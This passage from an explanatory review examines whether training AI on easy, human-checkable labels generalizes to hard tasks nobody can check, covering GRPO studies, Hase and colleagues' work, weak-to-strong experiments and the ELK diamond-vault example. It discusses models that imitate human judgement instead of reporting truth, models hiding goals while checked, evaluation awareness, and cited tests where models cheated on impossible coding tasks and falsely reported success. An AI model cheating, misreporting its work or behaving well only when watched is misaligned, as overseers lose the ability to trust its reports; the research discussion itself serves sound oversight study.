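The way GRPO trains a model explains this. The model answers each problem several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers are right, none is above average and the model learns nothing. For Qwen3-4B, only 3.7% of training steps on easy problems produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, compared with 34.1% on hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker to begin with and still got many easy problems wrong, so 20.9% of its training steps on easy problems produced a mixture, and easy training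 worked almost as well as hard training.

This is less of a contradiction than the paper's title suggests. Every GSM8k problem is grade-school arithmetic, so people can label even the hardest tenth. The experiment shows that, among the problems people can check, a laboratory should choose the ones its model gets wrong. It provides little evidence about harder kinds of problem. Pikus and colleagues also tested one model on 15 much harder competition problems. The version trained on hard problems solved six, only one more than the easy-trained version and the original model, which each solved five.

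Two further studies had similar results. *Chart-RL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts. When trained on easy tasks, the model soon reached about 90% accuracy on them, and its scores on two benchmarks then fell by about 1%. Training on hard tasks raised those scores by 17% and 12%. *POPE* (2026) added 256 easy mathematics problems to 256 hard ones. The model made faster early progress on the hard problems with this mixture, but ended up solving fewer of them than after training on the hard problems alone.

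Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained separate models on each of five difficulty levels of MATH. Models trained on hard levels did well on easier ones, while models trained on easy levels did poorly on harder ones. The models' average scores across all levels were nearly identical, which hid this difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the easy-trained models, because each level's benchmark was a model tested on the problems it was trained on. Still, Sun and colleagues' headline figure is also an average and could hide a similar difference.

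### What separates the positive results from the negative ones?

The size of the gap in difficulty between training and test questions matters under every definition of difficulty. Models usually transfer what they learn to slightly harder questions, but findings differ on how quickly the benefit fades as the gap grows. It faded slowly between school grades and quickly between Kordi and colleagues' bins, as one would expect if school grades barely separate the questions models find easy from those they find hard.

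The model's existing abilities matter at least as much. Llama-2-70b had probably already learned much of the science in its test questions. The hard problems in *POPE*, by contrast, required solutions that the model rarely or never reached by itself, and training on easy problems did not teach it how to search for them. In reinforcement learning, a problem also stops being useful for training once the model always solves it, even if its label is correct.

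The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy data were nearly as good as hard data, while Lin and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues asked whether training beat no training. A method can pass either test and fail the other. The studies also differ in models, subjects and training methods, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes. The positive result is best supported for pretrained models that already have the relevant knowledge, on questions that people find harder but models may not.

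## Does the result carry over to tasks that no human can check?

Hase and colleagues, like the researchers who followed them, graded models on questions with known answers. The hardest oversight problems have no answer key, so the step from these experiments to oversight depends on five premises:

1. People can reliably label an easy version of the task.
2. The model already has the knowledge or skill that the hard version needs.
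3. Easy labels lead the model to answer correctly, and not merely as a human labeller would.
4. The gap in difficulty that the researchers tested resembles the gap that matters in practice.
5. The model behaves the same way whether or not people can check its answers.

Hase and colleagues became more cautious about this step as they revised the paper. Their January 2024 abstract ended with the suggestion that the oversight problem "may be easier than previously thought". The abstract published that August ends with the narrower finding that generalization is "surprisingly strong for the tasks studied", although the sentence about oversight is still in the conclusion. They also softened a claim about model size, concluding at first that oversight "does not become harder as models scale up" and later only that easy supervision "remains effective".

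The published version adds a limitations section, in which Hase and colleagues warn that the results may not hold where almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable labels, as with unsolved scientific questions. Their headline figure of 70% to 100% is unchanged from the earlier version, so the revision changed their interpretation more than their results.

### Can people label an easy version?

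Humans can check answers to school science questions. In the first version of the paper, Hase and colleagues noted that people had labelled all four datasets effectively, although the researchers themselves "certainly could not have". They also explained that they did not test on much harder questions because errors in the answer keys would make the scores less reliable. Researchers are therefore least able to grade the tests that most resemble tasks no human can check.

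Some important tasks have no obvious easy version. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. They argue that this research involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, and that human judgement on many of them is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what experiments on weaker, safer models imply about a more capable one, and combining many results that may all share the same mistake. People judge some fuzzy tasks very well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but training a model on those judgements seems unlikely to help it weigh safety evidence.

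Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that scalable oversight researchers there spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve. If so, the tasks that people can label may differ from the important ones in kind as well as in difficulty.

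### Does the model already have the knowledge?

Hase and colleagues designed their experiments around models that probably knew the answers already. In the first version of the paper, they explained that they had not used questions about events after the models' training data ended because they wanted to elicit knowledge "that we suspect they may know", not answers from a model with no relevant information. Easy examples cannot elicit knowledge that a model lacks. They used hard examples as the ceiling for the same reason.

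In an interview with Hase, Filan raised two possibilities for what the results mean for oversight. They could be unrepresentative, because people will want future systems to do things they don't already know how to do, or they could be very good news, because models know much more than they appear to and need only a nudge. Hase replied that these are different use cases. He found the results promising for steering a system that is already competent, provided that hard questions with known answers are a fair stand-in for questions that people really cannot label. He thought a "truly novel" task, which the training data may not have prepared the model for, was more like the tasks in older research on compositional generalization, where neural networks often failed.

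A task that nobody can check could fall into either group. A model that has read most of the published literature in biology might be able to answer a question that no single biologist could, because the relevant facts are scattered across several fields. Easy labels might well be enough to elicit that answer, but they are less likely to be enough if the answer depends on a method that nobody has invented.

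Burns and colleagues raised a similar concern, which they call pretraining leakage, about their own experiments. Simple science questions like theirs very likely appear in some form in the pretraining data of the GPT-4 series. Future models may instead acquire superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning, without seeing a person demonstrate them, and such abilities may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. This could explain why Hase and colleagues got their highest recovery on MMLU from prompting, but so could the small training sets they used for the other methods.

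Some evidence suggests that elicitation can work without leakage. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a stronger vision model. The stronger model had been pretrained only on unlabeled images, so it had never seen the category names, yet it became significantly more accurate than AlexNet. The test still used categories that people can recognize.

Contamination is a separate problem, because Hase and colleagues could not verify that their test questions were absent from the models' training data. They therefore could not rule out that the models had memorized some of the answers. Easy examples are supposed to elicit knowledge such as what a model learned from a biology textbook. Memorizing test answers would not help a model with unsolved questions, which have no published answers.

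Contamination could inflate the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), though not automatically, since it could raise all three scores in the formula. If any well-formed prompt helps the model recall memorized answers, easy and hard examples would work equally well, and the SGR would be close to 100%. Such recall would not help with unsolved questions, because the model cannot have memorized their answers.

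This is a greater concern for ARC than for MMLU. Llama-2-70b got about half of the college MMLU questions wrong, so it had not memorized most of the answers. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that both benchmarks overlapped heavily with Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but that contamination generally raised accuracy on ARC and had little effect on MMLU. Hase and colleagues' most precise results also come from ARC.

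Hase and colleagues recommend that future studies use private test questions, or questions written after the models' training data ended. New questions about old knowledge would prevent memorization and still leave knowledge to elicit from the model. Hase later asked whether it is a problem if the pretraining data contain information highly relevant to the test, and whether researchers should choose tasks that models can memorize or tasks that require extreme extrapolation. The answer depends on whether the aim is to steer a competent system or to get it to do something new.

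### Truthful answers or imitated judgement?

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed a training strategy that they called "generalize from easy questions to hard questions". They accepted that it might work, but said it could fail if a model has the right knowledge and still learns to report something else.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted result looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict the fake picture, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers want to train an extra component, the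 reporter, to use that internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can label only situations that people understand, so they train the reporter on those.

Two very different reporters would get every training label right. The "direct translator" reads the diamond's location from the system's internal model, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

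| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber openly takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera clumsily | An obviously fake diamond | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | A convincing fake diamond | No | **Yes** |

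People can label only the first three situations, where both reporters are always right. In the fourth, the one that matters, the human simulator gives the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues add that if the labellers make even one mistake in the training data, the human simulator will fit the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

It is unclear which of the two reporters training would produce. Christiano and colleagues thought direct translation might be more natural, since the system has already worked out what is happening in the vault. They reject a strategy if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, so the example shows that failure is possible but not how likely it is. The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* compares two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and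 one with it stolen. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ between them.

Science questions can pose the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues recount that 19th-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that they thought light waves travelled through, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. If a laboratory in 1880 had a model that had somehow worked out that there is no aether, it could train the model on school physics. The model would give the same answers about levers and pulleys whether it learned to be truthful or to imitate physicists. Its answers about the aether would differ, and an examiner in 1880 would mark the imitator's answer right.

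Hase and colleagues' tests have the same limitation. Their answer keys record what experts believe, so a model that imitates experts would score as well as one that reports the truth. In the first version of the paper, they acknowledged that the training signal is "underspecified" when the SGR is below 100%, meaning that easy examples do not fully determine how the model should answer hard questions. The diamond example suggests that the signal can be underspecified even at 100%.

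The results provide mixed evidence against a cruder kind of imitation, in which third-grade examples make Llama-2-70b answer like someone who knows only third-grade science. Such imitation should lower the model's score on college questions. With prompting, third-grade examples raised the score by three points, but with a linear probe or QLoRA, training on them did worse than using no examples.

Clean labels also seem to avoid one cause of imitation. Hase told Filan that his team could fit the easy data as closely as they liked. Longer prompts usually helped on hard questions, as did more training data for the probe. Burns and colleagues trained on flawed labels. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once, apparently because it had begun to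 copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on ordinary language tasks, but researchers need correct labels to know when to stop.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last. Their strong models had not learned to imitate weak models in pretraining, whereas future models will have learned from huge amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. A human supervisor may therefore be much easier to imitate than a small model.

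### How far is a college exam from an unsolved problem?

The widest gap that Hase and colleagues tested was between third-grade and college questions. They argue that this is large by the field's standards, since other researchers had called for tests from third grade to twelfth. But specialists can answer college questions. An unsolved problem differs from these by more than a grade level, since it may have remained unsolved because nobody knows how to approach it.

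A laboratory could measure how quickly the benefit of easy labels fades as questions get harder, using questions it can check, and then extrapolate to questions it can't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that anyone who relies on generalization must make a prediction of this kind. Extrapolating is difficult because the rate of decline in the later studies varied with the dataset and the definition of difficulty.

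Models may also behave differently when a task is beyond them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, but the tests illustrate a weakness of easy training data. The labeller knows the answer to every question in an easy dataset, so the data contains no examples in which the right response is to admit failure.

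Mathematics allows a partial test, because a proof checker can confirm an answer that no person knew before. Proof checkers such as Lean are programs that verify every step of a formally written proof. Researchers could give a model easy statements labelled true or false, ask it whether open conjectures are true, and grade its answers when a checked proof or disproof appears. The model could not have memorized the answers, and if it was right where most mathematicians had expected the opposite, it could not have been merely imitating them.

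Such a test would show whether easy labels can elicit correct answers to some questions that nobody had solved, but not whether they can do so for fuzzy tasks, which no program can grade. The sample would also be biased, because it would include only conjectures that someone or some system had settled. A laboratory with a proof checker can use it to train the model on hard problems directly, so the case for relying on easy labels is strongest where no checker exists.

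### Would the model behave the same way unchecked?

Filan raised the more worrying possibility that a model might cooperate with people only while doing so serves a hidden goal. Such a model could answer every checkable question correctly, easy or hard. Neither more training on easy questions nor a high SGR would reveal the problem.

Hase agreed that knowing biology is different from being aligned with human values. Almost any model benefits from learning facts in pretraining, but it is less clear that pretraining would make a model act on human values. He told Filan he would like to see similar experiments on models that learn what people want from incomplete feedback, and that the results might be worse. Burns and colleagues had already found fairly weak generalization on their preference task. Even with extra training on the conversations and a stopping point chosen with correct labels,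 they recovered only about 30% to 40% of the gap.

Experiments on values would still need what Hase called a setting "where we can check". Researchers can hide the check from the model, but a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice evaluations, and the final model was less aware of them and less misaligned. His best guess is that test awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the real improvement in Anthropic's models. This is modest evidence that models don't behave well in tests only because they recognize the tests, but it comes from situations in which people could still read and judge what the model did.

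### Current views on relying on generalization

Leike is optimistic about alignment overall, but he writes in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can understand what models produce. A November 2025 Alignment Forum post, *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, similarly argues that the misaligned behaviour researchers have met so far is the easy version, because they can easily verify that it is misaligned. One commenter doubted that this particular problem would get much harder, arguing that models pick up misaligned personas from human-level pretraining data.

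Leike thinks people need only build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Experts could read and understand what such a model does because it would be working in their own field. If he is right, easy-to-hard generalization would have to cover only a small gap at each stage, and the experimental evidence is best for small gaps.

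Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that experts would catch the important errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of a test to the model taking it. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment they might go unnoticed until a dangerous system is deployed. The argument applies even if the agents have no hidden goals.

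Even so, Bowkis and colleagues consider generalization one of the two leading options for training AI on tasks that people judge badly. The other is to improve the training signal. They think existing ways of doing this may fail too, because no one has a good way to combine judgements on the separate parts of a task when the same mistake may affect several of them.
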